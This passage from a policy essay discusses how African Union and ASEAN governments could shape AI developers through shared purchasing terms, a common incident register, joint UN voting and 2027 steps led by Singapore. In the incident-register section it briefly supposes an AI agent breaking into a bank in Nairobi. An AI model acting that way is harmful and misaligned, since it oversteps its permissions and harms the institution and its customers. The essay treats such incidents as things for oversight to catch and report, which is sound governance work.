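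Buyers' bargaining power is limited, though. If ten governments each spent €5 million a year with a developer whose turnover is €30 billion, they would provide about 0.17% of its income. The developer might fill in an incident form to keep that business, but it would not delay its next model. Shared purchasing conditions also fail if one government drops them in return for a discount. Schools and ministries often get AI tools free, without a tender, so the conditions should also cover free offers.

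**A common incident register** would let governments find patterns that none could see alone. If a triage tool made the same dangerous mistake twice a year in each of ten countries, the register would collect twenty cases a year, while each health ministry would see only two. The African Union's strategy includes public registers of the AI systems used in member states, listing who is affected, any incidents and how to complain. A common form would make these registers comparable.

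Most of the entries would concern present uses. The register would also record a break-in by an AI agent at a bank in Nairobi, if the bank noticed and was willing to report it. It would miss incidents inside a developer's own test environment, and governments might leave out their own surveillance systems. With these gaps, an empty register could look like evidence of safety, so the bloc should publish how many systems each member has listed alongside the number of incidents. A country with 200 listed systems and no incidents in three years is probably underreporting.

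**A joint voice** is the only one of these instruments aimed at decisions about how developers build frontier models. African Union members hold 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly and ASEAN members hold 11, about a third in total. The Assembly's resolutions generally don't bind states, but a large group of votes can influence what an international body studies and whom it appoints.

Both blocs are a long way from using this influence. The African Union attributes this to the cost of travel, a shortage of technical expertise and the loss of African specialists to other countries. Iluobe and Selvan note that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. In Southeast Asia, Singapore called at the UN in September 2026 for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, but it did so in its own national statement,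 according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

Members may also want different things. A government that depends on American models and one that depends on Chinese models could both sign a call for "responsible AI" and disagree about everything else. Phar and Li (2026), in *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own*, argue that the planned channel between Washington and Beijing will not protect Southeast Asia from collateral damage. Both blocs could make a narrower, more useful demand by asking the two governments to warn, within a fixed number of hours, any other country that an incident affects. Each member would need an official on call who could receive the warning and understand it.

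### What to do in 2027

A bloc with little money could begin with the contract terms, because they would supply the register with reports that no law requires. The African Union could publish model clauses during the 2027 review, without waiting for its core projects in 2028, and ask a few large buyers to use them first.

Singapore will chair ASEAN in 2027 and plans to promote shared AI tools for the region's firms, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). Singapore could make incident reporting a condition of using the tools and send the reports to the network in Kuala Lumpur. That would give the network practical work without requiring governments to agree on how dangerous advanced AI will be.
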